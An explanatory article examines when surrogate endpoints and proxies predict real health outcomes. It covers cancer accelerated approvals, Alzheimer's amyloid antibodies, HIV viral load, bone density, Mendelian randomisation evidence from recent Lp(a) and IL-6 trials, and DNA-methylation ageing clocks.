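Cancer drugs accounted for more than 80% of accelerated approvals between 2010 and 2020. Regulators usually base such approvals on the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. Sometimes they use progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies.

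Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed 46 FDA accelerated approvals of cancer drugs, granted between 2013 and 2017, for at least five years. In 43% of cases, the drug later improved survival or quality of life, according to OncLive's *In 5-Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer*. Another 41% showed no improvement in either, and the remaining 15% had no results yet. By then, companies had withdrawn 22% of the 46 from the market, according to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024).

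*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covered 166 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to regular approval, and companies had withdrawn 30. Only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials for the converted approvals showed longer survival. Thirty-five reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement.

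A drug without a proven survival benefit may still help. Patients in the control group often receive it once their cancer progresses, which narrows the difference in survival, and some trials end too early to show a difference. But in many cases nobody will find out whether the drug helps patients live longer. *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024) reports that 29 of 48 conversions from accelerated to regular approval relied on surrogate endpoints again.

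How well these surrogates predict survival depends on the cancer. In advanced bowel cancer, progression-free survival used to be an excellent surrogate but is now only a moderate one. In metastatic breast cancer, one analysis put the trial-level R² for progression-free survival at about 0.2. FDA researchers examined 14 trials in advanced lung cancer, with more than 12,000 patients, and found an R² of 0.09 for response rate and 0.08 for progression-free survival. Yet patients whose tumours shrank lived longer than those whose tumours didn't.

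The response rate may be informative. The drugs in Tibau's study that went on to regular approval had a median response rate of 38%. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reports a median of 24% for 23 withdrawn approvals that rested on trials without a control group. But the two ranges overlap a lot, so a high response rate is no guarantee. Some drugs given accelerated approval, such as the leukaemia drug imatinib, greatly improved patients' outcomes.

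### Amyloid in Alzheimer's disease

People with Alzheimer's disease have plaques of a protein called amyloid in their brains, and rare mutations that increase amyloid cause the disease at an early age. Several antibodies clear most of the plaques. The table gives their effect on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning after about 18 months, or 27 months for gantenerumab.

| Antibody and trial | Points less decline than placebo | Statistically significant? |
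|---|---|---|
| Aducanumab, EMERGE (high dose) | 0.39 | Yes |
| Aducanumab, ENGAGE (high dose) | −0.03 | No |
| Gantenerumab, GRADUATE I | 0.31 | No |
| Gantenerumab, GRADUATE II | 0.19 | No |
| Lecanemab, CLARITY AD | 0.45 | Yes |
| Donanemab, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2 | 0.70 | Yes |

Biogen stopped both aducanumab trials early because an interim analysis predicted failure, and it found the benefit in one of them, EMERGE, only when it analysed the complete data. The FDA's outside advisers were unconvinced, but in June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval on the grounds that clearing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 without completing the confirmatory trial. Lecanemab and donanemab have regular approval because their trials showed that they slowed decline.

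Five of the six differences favour the antibody, and donanemab, which cleared the most amyloid, had the largest effect. Removing amyloid therefore seems to predict a small benefit. In the lecanemab trial, patients on the drug declined by 1.21 points, nearly three-quarters of the 1.66-point decline on placebo, even though the drug removed most of their plaque. Other processes must be causing much of the damage by the time people have symptoms.

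Researchers disagree about whether patients would notice half a point. A common estimate of the smallest noticeable change is 1 to 2 points. Supporters of the drugs reply that the gap could widen over the years and that treatment before symptoms begin might achieve more. Amyloid scans also don't measure side effects. Brain swelling occurred in 13% of patients on lecanemab and 24% of those on donanemab. Most had no symptoms, but a few patients died.

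The evidence from antibodies does not apply to every drug that lowers amyloid. Verubecestat, a pill that blocks an enzyme needed to make amyloid, greatly reduced the protein in patients' spinal fluid, but it made cognition slightly worse in people with early symptoms.

### HIV viral load

HIV destroys CD4 cells, and patients develop AIDS when too few are left to fight infections. In the early 1990s, researchers hoped to judge drugs by their effect on the CD4 count. The Concorde trial tested this in 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms, who took the drug zidovudine either immediately or only once they became ill. Immediate treatment raised CD4 counts for years, but 92% of that group were alive after three years, compared with 94% of those assigned to wait.

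Viral load, the amount of HIV genetic material in the blood, proved a better surrogate. Combinations of three drugs suppressed the virus far more than earlier treatments had. In a trial of 1,156 patients, 6% of those on three drugs developed AIDS or died over about nine months, compared with 11% of those on two. Drugs that attack the virus in several other ways have since had similar benefits when they keep it suppressed, and the FDA accepts sustained suppression as a basis for regular approval.

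The early statistical evidence was weaker than this record. Researchers pooled 16 trials of the first class of HIV drugs and found that the same difference between treatments in viral load and CD4 count did not always come with the same difference in illness. Those drugs reduced the virus only partly and for a limited time. The surrogate became more reliable once treatments could suppress the virus almost completely.

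The later ESPRIT trial tested whether patients benefit from a drug that raises their CD4 count without attacking the virus. In the trial, 4,111 people took HIV drugs with or without interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein that makes CD4 cells multiply. Those on interleukin-2 had on average 160 more CD4 cells per cubic millimetre of blood, but they were about as likely as the others to die or develop a serious infection. A higher count was therefore a good sign when it resulted from suppressing the virus, but of little value when interleukin-2 raised it directly.

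### Bone mineral density

Osteoporosis drugs have to prevent fractures, which are infrequent, so Phase III trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million or more, according to *Proxy Praxis*, an article by IFP, a US think tank that favours wider use of surrogates. A scan can measure bone mineral density in minutes, but regulators stopped trusting it as a surrogate in the 1990s, after a trial in which fluoride made bones denser without reducing fractures.

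In 2013, a group of academics began a project called SABRE to find out whether bone density could replace fractures as the endpoint in trials. About 15 companies held the data they needed. The group eventually obtained individual records for 160,000 patients in 52 trials, according to UCSF, where one of its leaders works. In *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD*, Vilaca, Schini and colleagues (2024) compared the drugs' effects on hip density after two years with their effects on fractures, using 14 or 15 placebo-controlled trials for each type of fracture.

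| Fracture | Trial-level R² (95% interval) | Gain in density needed to predict a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Spine, on X-ray | 0.73 (0.33–0.84) | 1.4% |
| All that caused symptoms | 0.71 (0.32–0.83) | 2.0% |
| Outside the spine | 0.53 (0.11–0.72) | 2.1% |
| Hip | 0.41 (0.02–0.65) | 3.1% |

The last column is the surrogate threshold effect, measured as the difference from placebo. Bone density predicts spine fractures well but is least reliable for hip fractures, which are the most dangerous. About a quarter of patients die within a year of a hip fracture. Hip fractures are also the rarest of these fractures, so noise in the trials may explain part of the weak prediction.

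Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, checked whether the results depended on the type of drug. Most osteoporosis drugs slow the breakdown of bone. Excluding drugs that work differently hardly changed the R², and the results for those drugs mostly fell close to the regression line or showed fewer fractures than it predicted. This is encouraging, but only two of the trials with two-year density data tested such drugs.

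The group applied to the FDA in 2018. In March 2024, the agency promised a decision within 10 months, according to ASBMR (2024), the bone research society that supported the project. The decision came on 19 December 2025, when the FDA (2025) qualified the two-year change in hip density as a validated surrogate for phase III trials in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. It was the first surrogate endpoint to qualify under a programme that Congress created in 2016. IFP says the effort took 12 years because of scattered data, slow review and a budget of only about $2 million. No company had much reason to pay for something its competitors could use for free.

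Kawaguchi (2026), in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, cautions that a drug with a truly new mechanism may need more evidence. IFP considers fluoride a special case, because it changes the mineral itself and makes bone brittle, and argues that today's animal tests would catch such a drug. IFP is probably right about fluoride, but its argument doesn't address harm outside the skeleton.

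Merck's osteoporosis drug odanacatib, for example, reduced fractures about as much as its effect on bone density predicted, but Merck abandoned it because it increased strokes. In the main trial, with about 16,000 women, 1.7% of those on the drug had a stroke, compared with 1.3% on placebo. A trial with bone density as its endpoint might enrol 500 women. At the same rates, it would record about four strokes on the drug and three on placebo, a difference nobody would notice.

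### What separates the two groups

Whether a surrogate helps cause the outcome explains much of why some held up and others misled. HIV causes AIDS, and weak bones break more easily, so a drug that suppresses the virus or strengthens bone acts on the cause. Extra heartbeats, by contrast, seem to have been mainly a sign of a damaged heart. Amyloid shows that a causal role isn't enough, because a cause that matters early in a disease may matter much less by the time patients are treated.

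Doctors also relied on extra heartbeats and HDL as surrogate endpoints without large trials linking changes in these markers to changes in survival. For bone density, trials of several types of drug have linked changes in the marker to changes in fracture risk. Such evidence for HDL would still not have exposed torcetrapib's off-target effects.

A surrogate can miss a drug's side effects, and how much that matters depends on how much the drug can help. Untreated HIV eventually kills almost everyone who has it, so a drug that suppresses the virus would have to be very toxic to do more harm than good. In CAST, only 3.5% of patients on placebo died in ten months, so even a perfect drug could have saved no more than that, and a fairly uncommon side effect could cancel the benefit. Surrogates are therefore riskiest for drugs that prevent disease in people who are mostly well, although those are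 also the drugs for which they would save the most time.

### Should regulators accept more surrogates?

Surrogate endpoints attract investment by shortening trials. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* cites a 2015 study that compared blood cancers, where surrogates supported about 92% of approvals, with solid tumours, where they supported about half. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research spending. The study estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. Blood cancers differ in other ways that could attract companies, such as being easier to sample, so surrogates probably don't explain the whole 112% difference.

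Teslo's main example is osteoporosis. Its phase III trials succeed 84% of the time, compared with 58% across all diseases, and the ovariectomised rat is a good animal model for it. Yet only two drug candidates remain in late-stage development. She blames the cost of trials that count fractures, and IFP expects trials that measure bone density instead to cost less than $100 million. If she is right, better predictions of which drugs will work do little for a disease while it remains so expensive to prove that they work. Competition from cheap generic drugs may also be part of the reason, and a new surrogate wouldn't change that.

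The case against accepting more surrogates rests mostly on evidence from cancer drugs. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated the effects of 90 accelerated approvals on 178,708 patients in Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people. Only 45% of the patients received a drug that lengthens survival, and 17% received one for a use that companies later withdrew. Early access added about 76,000 years of life and cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the gain. Breast cancer drugs cost $4.5 million per year of life gained.

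By these figures, waiting for survival data would have shortened the lives of many patients with melanoma and lung cancer by months or years, but most of the other approvals achieved little. Naci and colleagues counted only the benefit of getting each drug sooner. They did not count drugs that companies developed only because a faster approval route existed, which could be the largest benefit, or changes in quality of life, which could be for better or worse.

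Faster confirmation would reduce the harm from mistakes while keeping accelerated approval available. In Tibau's study, the median time to regular approval was 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already under way at accelerated approval, and 5.6 years when it wasn't. Since December 2022, the FDA has been able to require these trials to start before accelerated approval. Naci and colleagues want the trials to measure survival. Governments could also fund projects like SABRE, which pooled old trial data, since $2 million is tiny compared with the cost of one fracture trial.

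Safety is harder to establish. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in strokes from 1.3% to 1.7%, researchers would need about 29,000 people, far more than a trial of bone density requires. They could look for such harms in health records after approval, when many more people take the drug, but some of those people would have strokes before researchers detected the risk.

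## Can genetic variants stand in for a randomised trial?

Some people inherit a gene variant that keeps their cholesterol slightly low for life. If they also have fewer heart attacks, a drug that lowers cholesterol may prevent heart attacks. Researchers call this kind of inference Mendelian randomisation. It gives them decades of follow-up without a new trial, and it correctly favoured drugs that lower LDL cholesterol over drugs that raise HDL. But in 2026, two large trials found no benefit from drugs that genetic studies had supported.

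### The method

A parent with two versions of a gene passes one of them to each child at random. Carriers of a variant should therefore resemble non-carriers on average in diet, income, smoking and everything else the variant doesn't affect, much as the two arms of a randomised trial do. By contrast, people with low cholesterol may differ from people with high cholesterol in all these ways. Illness can also change a person's cholesterol, but not the variants they inherited.

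The method depends on three assumptions:

1. The variant changes the factor of interest, such as cholesterol.
2. The variant and the disease have no common cause, such as ancestry.
3. The variant affects the disease only through that factor.

If these hold, researchers can estimate the factor's effect as a ratio:

effect of factor on disease = variant's effect on disease / variant's effect on factor

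In an invented study, 20,000 people carry a variant that lowers LDL by 0.2 mmol/L, and 80,000 people don't. Heart disease develops in 8.7% of the carriers and 10% of the others. The odds ratio is 0.86, and its natural logarithm is −0.154. Dividing that by −0.2 gives 0.77, the rise in the log odds of heart disease for each extra mmol/L of LDL. Lowering LDL by 1 mmol/L would therefore multiply the odds by e^−0.77, or 0.46, a 54% reduction.

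Dividing by 0.2 also multiplies the uncertainty by five. Even with 100,000 people, the 95% confidence interval for that reduction runs from 39% to 65%. The variant also did not lower anyone's LDL by 1 mmol/L, so the estimate assumes the effect stays proportional well beyond the range of the data.

### How the assumptions fail

The first assumption fails when a variant hardly changes the factor, which makes it a "weak instrument". Researchers measure a variant's strength with the F statistic. In a large study, F is roughly the share of the factor's variation that the variant explains, multiplied by the number of people. In a study of 10,000 people, a variant that explains 0.1% of the variation has an F of about 10, the usual minimum. Below that, the estimate becomes biased as well as imprecise. If researchers measure the factor and the disease in the same people, the estimate moves towards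 the ordinary correlation, including its confounding. If they use two separate groups, it moves towards zero, so they can miss a real cause.

Population structure can violate the second assumption. If a variant is common in a region where people eat a lot of salt, carriers will have more strokes even if the variant does nothing. Researchers usually adjust for ancestry, but comparing siblings is safer because they inherit their variants from the same two parents. In ordinary genetic analyses, greater height seemed to lead to more education, but the effect almost disappeared when researchers compared siblings.

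The third assumption fails when a variant has several effects. Many variants that raise HDL also lower triglycerides, another blood fat, so if carriers have fewer heart attacks, higher HDL might not be the cause.

Researchers can look for this problem when they have many variants, because each one gives its own estimate. Suppose four variants each give an estimate of 0.4 and a fifth gives 1.4, which suggests that the fifth has another effect. The average of the five is 0.6, but the median is still 0.4, so some researchers use a weighted median, which is reliable if valid variants supply at least half of the weight. Another check, MR-Egger, plots each variant's effect on the disease against its effect on the factor and fits a line. If the line predicts an effect on the disease for a variant with no effect on the factor, the variants probably have other effects that push in one direction. But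 MR-Egger is imprecise, and it assumes that these other effects are unrelated to how strongly the variants change the factor.

These checks can't detect an error that all the variants share. When researchers study a single protein as a drug target, they often take all the variants from its gene. If the protein has a second function, every variant may affect that function too. This is less of a problem when predicting the effects of a drug that blocks the protein, because the drug would also affect both functions. But researchers may credit the benefit to the wrong factor, then develop a drug that changes that factor by another route.

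### A lifetime of low LDL compared with five years

Even a valid genetic estimate measures the effect of a lifelong difference, while a trial measures the effect of a few years of treatment, usually in middle age or later. LDL is the best factor for comparing the two, because researchers have studied it in both ways many times. A European Atherosclerosis Society panel (2017) compared the reduction in heart and artery disease for each mmol/L of lower LDL:

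| Type of study | Typical duration | Reduction per mmol/L |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 52 years | 54% |
| Observational | 12 years | 33% |
| Randomised trials, mostly of statins | 5 years | 22% |

As a forecast for a five-year trial, the genetic figure would be more than twice the true benefit. On the logarithmic scale that researchers use for the ratio, the effect of treatment is nearly a third of the lifelong effect.

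The difference in duration doesn't fully explain this fraction. LDL builds up in artery walls over decades, and if only accumulated exposure mattered, five years of treatment should have about a tenth of the effect of 52 years. Treatment does better than that, perhaps because it also makes existing deposits less likely to rupture. Researchers therefore needed trials to learn how to convert a genetic effect into a treatment effect, and the "nearly a third" they found for LDL may not apply to any other factor. Amyloid, for example, can cause Alzheimer's disease, but removing it after symptoms begin helps only a little.

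The gap was even larger for PCSK9, a protein that reduces the liver's ability to clear LDL from the blood. In 2006, Cohen and colleagues reported on 3,363 Black Americans, about 2.6% of whom had a variant that disabled one copy of the gene. Carriers had 28% less LDL and 88% less heart disease over 15 years. Only one carrier developed heart disease, so the 88% figure is very uncertain. In the FOURIER trial, the PCSK9 blocker evolocumab lowered LDL by 59%, about twice as much as the variant, but reduced major cardiovascular events by only 15% over a median of 2.2 years. In a later trial, *Evolocumab in Patients without a Previous Myocardial Infarction or Stroke*, the drug reduced heart attacks, strokes and deaths from coronary disease by 25% over a median of 4.6 years.

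PCSK9 is still the method's best success. Genetic studies correctly predicted, years before the trials, that blocking the protein would prevent heart disease. They also gave some early evidence on safety. Researchers found a healthy 32-year-old woman with no working copy of the gene and almost no LDL, so people can evidently live without the protein. Genetic evidence can't show side effects specific to one drug molecule, such as torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure.

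### HDL and C-reactive protein

Voight and colleagues (2012) compared LDL and HDL. The CRP Coronary Heart Disease Genetics Collaboration (2011) studied C-reactive protein (CRP), which the liver releases during inflammation. All three are associated with heart disease in ordinary studies, but the genetic estimates show a clear association only for LDL. The table gives odds or risk ratios for heart disease (heart attack alone for LDL and HDL) when each factor is one standard deviation higher.

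| Factor | Ordinary association | Genetic estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LDL | 1.54 | 2.13 (1.69–2.69) |
| HDL | 0.62 | 0.93 (0.68–1.26) |
| CRP | 1.33 | 1.00 (0.90–1.13) |

The interval for HDL is wide enough to include a moderate benefit. Voight and colleagues also ran a more precise test, using a variant in the gene for endothelial lipase, an enzyme that breaks down HDL. The variant raises HDL with little effect on other blood fats. If HDL were protective, carriers should have had a 13% lower risk of heart attack, but their risk was about the same as everyone else's (odds ratio 0.99, 0.88–1.11). Later trials of drugs that raise HDL were consistent with this result. No large trial has tested a drug that lowers CRP alone, so the evidence on CRP is less direct.

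Genetic studies have misled researchers too. A common variant raises homocysteine, an amino acid in the blood, and published studies suggested that it also raised the risk of heart disease by about 15%. But trials of B vitamins, which lower homocysteine, did not find that they reduced this risk. Clarke and colleagues (2012) then analysed mostly unpublished data on more than 48,000 patients and found a difference in risk of only 2%, which could be due to chance. Researchers would have reached the right answer with the genetic method if they had published all their results.

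Nobody can calculate a fair success rate from these cases, because most concern heart disease and people often cite them for their memorable outcomes. Two recent trials offer a fairer test because the genetic predictions came before the results.

### Lipoprotein(a) and the HORIZON trial

Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is a particle like LDL with an extra protein attached. Genes set about 90% of a person's level, so it suits this method well. In *Association of LPA Variants With Risk of Coronary Disease* (2018), Burgess, Ference and colleagues estimated that each 10 mg/dL reduction in lifelong Lp(a) lowers the odds of coronary disease by about 6%. They also calculated that Lp(a) would have to fall by about 100 mg/dL to reduce coronary risk as much as lowering LDL by 1 mmol/L.

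The HORIZON trial tested pelacarsen, a Novartis drug that blocks production of Lp(a), in 8,322 people with cardiovascular disease and high Lp(a). HealthDay's *AHA* (2026) reports that after a year, median Lp(a) was 64 nmol/L on the drug and 233 on placebo. That difference is roughly 70 mg/dL, though the conversion is inexact because Lp(a) particles vary in size.

Burgess and colleagues' estimates imply that lifelong Lp(a) levels 70 mg/dL lower would reduce coronary disease by about 34%. If the conversion from lifelong to short-term effects were the same as for LDL, the trial should have found a reduction of about 12%. Other forecasts were somewhat more optimistic. *What's on the HORIZON with Lp(a)*, a set of slides by Blaha (June 2026), put the Lp(a) reduction needed for about 20% fewer events at 66 to 90 mg/dL. epocrates, a medical reference service, cites a model in which lowering Lp(a)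 by 50 mg/dL for five years would be enough, with a range of 27 to 138 mg/dL.

After a median of 4.7 years, 12.3% of patients on pelacarsen and 12.1% of those on placebo had a heart attack, a stroke, an urgent procedure to open an artery or a fatal cardiovascular event. A rough calculation from these figures rules out a reduction in these events of more than about 10%. Patients who started with at least 90 mg/dL of Lp(a) also did no better on the drug than on placebo.

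According to BioSpace's *Details from Novartis’ failed cardiovascular trial offer ‘little silver lining’ for rivals* (2026), 35% of patients on pelacarsen stopped treatment early, compared with 18% on placebo. This would have diluted any benefit. But among patients who took their treatment without interruption, 11% on pelacarsen and 10.1% on placebo had an event. BioSpace also reports a secondary analysis that appears to favour the drug, with rates of 9.1% on pelacarsen and 10.4% on placebo, but it includes fewer events than the main result. If researchers stopped counting events when patients stopped treatment, the drug group would have had fewer recorded events simply because more of its patients stopped.

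Treatment may also have come too late. EURweb's *Drug Cut Genetic Cholesterol 78%, But Heart Risks Didn't Fall*, a summary of NBC reporting, cites the cardiologist Karol Watson, who pointed out that the patients, aged 60 on average, had lived with high Lp(a) for decades. Watson also suggested that good treatment of LDL and blood pressure had left less risk to remove. Genetic studies mostly compare people who have had heart disease with people who haven't, so they provide little evidence about preventing a second heart attack in someone whose arteries are already diseased.

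In HealthDay's *Cardiologists Expected This New Drug To Prevent Heart Attacks* (2026), the cardiologist Harlan Krumholz drew the broader lesson that even a strong association doesn't prove causation. That is true, but researchers had much more than an ordinary association. Lp(a) may well help cause heart disease over a lifetime even though lowering it for five years does little. Researchers could not tell from the genetic data whether treatment could still limit the damage from Lp(a) or whether most of it was already done. A more capable analyst with the same data would have had the same problem, unless they could work out from other evidence how diseased arteries respond when Lp(a) falls.

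Amgen and Eli Lilly are still running large trials of drugs that lower Lp(a) more than pelacarsen does. Lilly's trial includes some people who have not yet had a heart attack or stroke, so it could help test whether pelacarsen was given too late. Analysts at Leerink Partners cut their estimate of the chance of success for Amgen's drug from 50% to 20%.

### Interleukin-6 and the ZEUS trial

Interleukin-6 (IL-6) is a signalling protein that makes the liver produce CRP. The genetic evidence on CRP suggests that lowering CRP itself does not prevent heart disease, but IL-6 acts earlier in the process and could still cause it. Two large studies in 2012 supported this idea. In one, each copy of a common variant in the gene for the IL-6 receptor reduced CRP by 7.5% and coronary disease by 3.4%.

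ZEUS tested ziltivekimab, an antibody that binds IL-6, in 6,376 people with artery disease, chronic kidney disease and raised CRP. The French drug reference publisher VIDAL's *Présentations au congrès de l'AHA d'études négatives* reports that the drug lowered CRP by 64%. A person would need about 13 copies of the variant to lower CRP that much, and nobody can have more than two. Extending the genetic effect that far gives a 36% lifelong reduction in disease, or about 13% in a trial if the conversion for LDL applies. Financial analysts at one firm had similar expectations, giving the drug a 55% chance of reducing events by at least 15%, according to Fierce Biotech's *Novo Nordisk left praying to Artemis and Hermes to salvage CKD program*.

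Heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths occurred in 17.6% of patients on ziltivekimab and 17.7% on placebo. Novo Nordisk, which makes the drug, reported a hazard ratio of 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11) and said that serious infections were more common on the drug. The interval only narrowly excludes the 13% reduction, and HORIZON's result excludes the predicted 12% by a similarly small margin.

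The variant also imitates the drug imperfectly. It makes cells shed IL-6 receptors into the blood, which weakens IL-6 signalling in some cells but raises the level of IL-6. Ziltivekimab removes free IL-6 from the blood. The variant and the drug could therefore affect arteries differently, even though both lower CRP.

The investigators suspect that their patients were too ill to benefit. Deaths were twice as common in ZEUS as in CANTOS, an earlier trial in which canakinumab reduced cardiovascular events by 15%. Canakinumab blocks interleukin-1β, a signal that acts before IL-6. But no subgroup in ZEUS benefited, and in CANTOS, patients with kidney disease seemed to benefit about as much as the rest. BioSpace's *Novo’s troubled cardio drug could find niche in less sick patients* reports that Novo Nordisk has ended two other phase III trials of ziltivekimab but is continuing ARTEMIS, in people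 who have just had a heart attack. These patients have less kidney disease and heart failure than those in ZEUS, so ARTEMIS will test this explanation better.

CANTOS contradicted a 2015 study of genetic variants that raise the body's natural blocker of interleukin-1. People with four of these variants had about 15% higher odds of coronary disease than people with none, which suggested that blocking interleukin-1 would do harm. The results may disagree because the natural blocker stops both forms of interleukin-1, while canakinumab stops only one. Inflammatory signals have many forms, receptors and feedback loops, so a variant and a drug that seem to do the same thing may not. The match is much closer for PCSK9, where both the variant and the drug leave less of the protein to act on the liver.

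### Genetic support and drug approval

Companies often justify a drug target with a different kind of genetic evidence. Minikel and colleagues (2024) classified each drug programme by whether human genetic studies had linked the drug's target to the disease or a very similar one. Programmes with this support were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase I to approval as those without it. For genes that cause rare inherited diseases, the ratio was 3.7.

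This claim is about the average success of many programmes. A programme counted as supported if the gene was linked to the disease, even if nobody had shown that the drug changed the protein's activity in the right direction or estimated how many patients it would help. Mendelian randomization, by contrast, estimates how much, and in which direction, changing one factor will affect one disease.

Even with a ratio of 2.6, most drugs with genetic support would fail. About 7% of the programmes had genetic support. If 6.7% of all drugs entering phase I win approval, as in Norstella's data, the approval rate would be about 16% (one in six) with genetic support and 6% without it. Pelacarsen and ziltivekimab are therefore no evidence against the finding of Minikel and colleagues.

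The comparison is observational, and companies may give targets with genetic support more money and better scientists. Some supported programmes are also unusually easy to get right, such as replacing a protein that a patient can't make. Still, the ratio changed little with the year researchers discovered the genetic link, which makes it less likely that they found most of the links because a drug had already worked. Genetic support is a good reason for a company to choose one target over otherwise similar ones, and it is available before anyone has made a molecule.

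### Mass-produced studies

Mendelian randomisation has become very easy to do. Researchers publish results from large genetic studies for millions of variants, and free software can combine a study of a possible cause with a study of a disease in minutes. A researcher can test hundreds of these pairs without collecting any data or knowing much about the diseases. If none of 1,000 tested factors has any effect, about 50 will still look significant at the usual 5% threshold, and researchers could publish a paper on each.

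Stender, Gellert-Kristensen and Davey Smith (2024) write in *Reclaiming mendelian randomization from the deluge of papers and misleading findings* that many recent Mendelian randomisation papers follow a template, repeat published analyses or report effects that make little biological sense. These papers often include all the standard sensitivity analyses, because the software that runs the main analysis runs those too. Davey Smith helped to develop the method, so he is not hostile to it.

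Some journals and publishers, including Frontiers, have responded by rejecting papers that rely only on public data unless the researchers confirm the result in some other way. Many also ask researchers to complete STROBE-MR, a 2021 checklist that requires them to explain their choice of variants and defend each assumption. The checklist makes bad work easier to recognise, but it doesn't reveal how many other pairs the researchers tested first. Researchers could show this by registering their analyses in advance, as trial investigators do, but nobody can easily verify that they hadn't already looked at the data, because anyone can download it.

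## Can ageing clocks shorten trials of longer life?

An ageing clock is a formula that estimates how far or how fast a person has aged, usually from chemical marks on the DNA in a blood sample. If treatments that slow a clock also lengthen life, researchers could test a longevity drug in two or three years instead of several decades. Some treatments have slowed clocks in randomised trials, but different clocks often gave different results, and nobody has shown that slowing one makes people live longer.

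### How large would a mortality trial be?

Suppose a drug cuts the death rate by 10% at every age. Among adults, the death rate doubles roughly every eight years, so this drug would add about one year of life. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, researchers need to observe about this many deaths:

31.4 / (ln HR)²

The hazard ratio (HR) is the death rate on the drug divided by the death rate on placebo. To detect an HR of 0.9, researchers need about 2,800 deaths. If 0.4% of healthy 50-year-olds die in a year, researchers would have to follow nearly 50,000 of them for ten years.

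A drug that slows ageing would be even harder to test, because it would make no difference at first. If it slows the rise in the death rate by 10%, people who have taken it for ten years have the death rate of people one year younger. The trial would record only about 5% fewer deaths, although the drug would eventually add more than two years of life.

| Effect of the drug | Age at start | Length of trial | People needed |
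|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the death rate by 10% | 50 | 10 years | 48,000 |
| Slows the rise in the death rate by 10% | 50 | 10 years | 215,000 |
| Cuts the death rate by 10% | 70 | 5 years | 33,000 |
| Halves the death rate | 70 | 2 years | 2,700 |

These figures assume that 1.5% of healthy 70-year-olds die each year and that nobody drops out. For comparison, the COSMOS trial of multivitamins and cocoa extract enrolled 21,442 older Americans and treated them for a median of 3.6 years, according to *Effects of cocoa extract supplementation and multivitamin/multimineral supplements on self-reported fractures*.

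The drug in the last row would add about eight years of life, so researchers would hardly need a proxy for it. Stifel's *Biopharma Market Update* (2025), a report by an investment bank, puts the cost of a mortality trial in older patients at less than $100 million. Proxies matter most for drugs that have modest effects, act slowly or work only if people start them in middle age.

### How researchers build a clock

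Cells attach small chemical tags called methyl groups to their DNA, and these tags help control which genes are active. The tags become more common with age at some sites on the DNA and rarer at others. A laboratory can measure what share of the DNA copies in a blood sample carry the tag at each of several hundred thousand sites.

The simplest clock predicts a person's age by multiplying the measurement at each site by a weight and adding up the results. Researchers have far more sites than people, so ordinary regression could match every age in the data by fitting noise, and would then fail on new people. They use penalised regression instead, which chooses the weights that minimise

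sum of squared errors + λ × sum of the absolute weights

Because of the penalty, a site gets a nonzero weight only if it improves the predictions enough, and most sites don't. Researchers choose the value of λ that gives the best predictions for people left out of the fitting. The usual version, the elastic net, adds a second penalty that spreads weight across sites that vary together. *Turning back time* (Johnson and Sinclair, 2026) reports that researchers in 2011 predicted age from three sites in saliva, with an average error of 3.5 years. Steve Horvath's 2013 clock uses 353 sites and works in many tissues.

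Later clocks use the same kind of regression but predict something other than calendar age:

- **PhenoAge** predicts a score based on age and nine blood measurements. Researchers had fitted the score to deaths among 9,926 Americans over 23 years.
- **GrimAge** estimates smoking history and the levels of several blood proteins from methylation, then combines them with age and sex to predict death.
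- **DunedinPACE** predicts how fast a person is ageing. Researchers tracked 19 measures of health in 817 New Zealanders of the same age, from 26 to 45, and fitted the clock to each person's rate of decline. A score of 1 means one year of ageing per calendar year.

### Why a perfect predictor of age would be useless

A clock that predicted calendar age perfectly would give the same reading for a healthy 60-year-old as for one who was dying. It would also give the same reading on a drug as on placebo, since drugs don't change calendar age. Any useful information in a clock like Horvath's is in its errors, the gaps between predicted and actual age. But researchers fit the clock to make those gaps as small as possible, so a better fit leaves less of that information.

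PhenoAge and GrimAge avoid this problem because their targets differ between people of the same age. But researchers trained them on differences between people, not on the effects of treatments. GrimAge predicts death partly because it detects smoking. A treatment that erased the traces of smoking from blood DNA but left the lungs damaged would lower GrimAge without preventing any deaths, much as some drugs raised HDL without preventing heart attacks.

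### Trials that moved the clocks

The table compares results from four randomised trials. "No change" means no statistically significant difference from the control group.

| Treatment | People analysed | PhenoAge | GrimAge | DunedinPACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calorie restriction, 2 years (CALERIE) | 197 | No change | No change | 2–3% slower |
| Omega-3, 3 years (DO-HEALTH) | 777 | Slower | No change | About 1% slower |
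| Multivitamin, 2 years (COSMOS) | 958 | Slower | Slower | No change |
| Cocoa extract, 2 years (COSMOS) | 958 | Slightly faster | No change | No change |
| Semaglutide, 32 weeks | 84 | Slower | Slower | 9% slower |

Healthy adults in the CALERIE trial, aged 38 on average, aimed to eat 25% less for two years but managed about 12%. In *Effect of long-term caloric restriction on DNA methylation measures of biological aging*, Waziry, Ryan and colleagues (2023) estimate that the distributions of changes in DunedinPACE overlapped by almost 90% between the dieters and the control group. They suggest that the dieters' slowing on this measure could correspond to a 10–15% lower risk of death, but this figure comes from studies of people whose DunedinPACE differed for other reasons.

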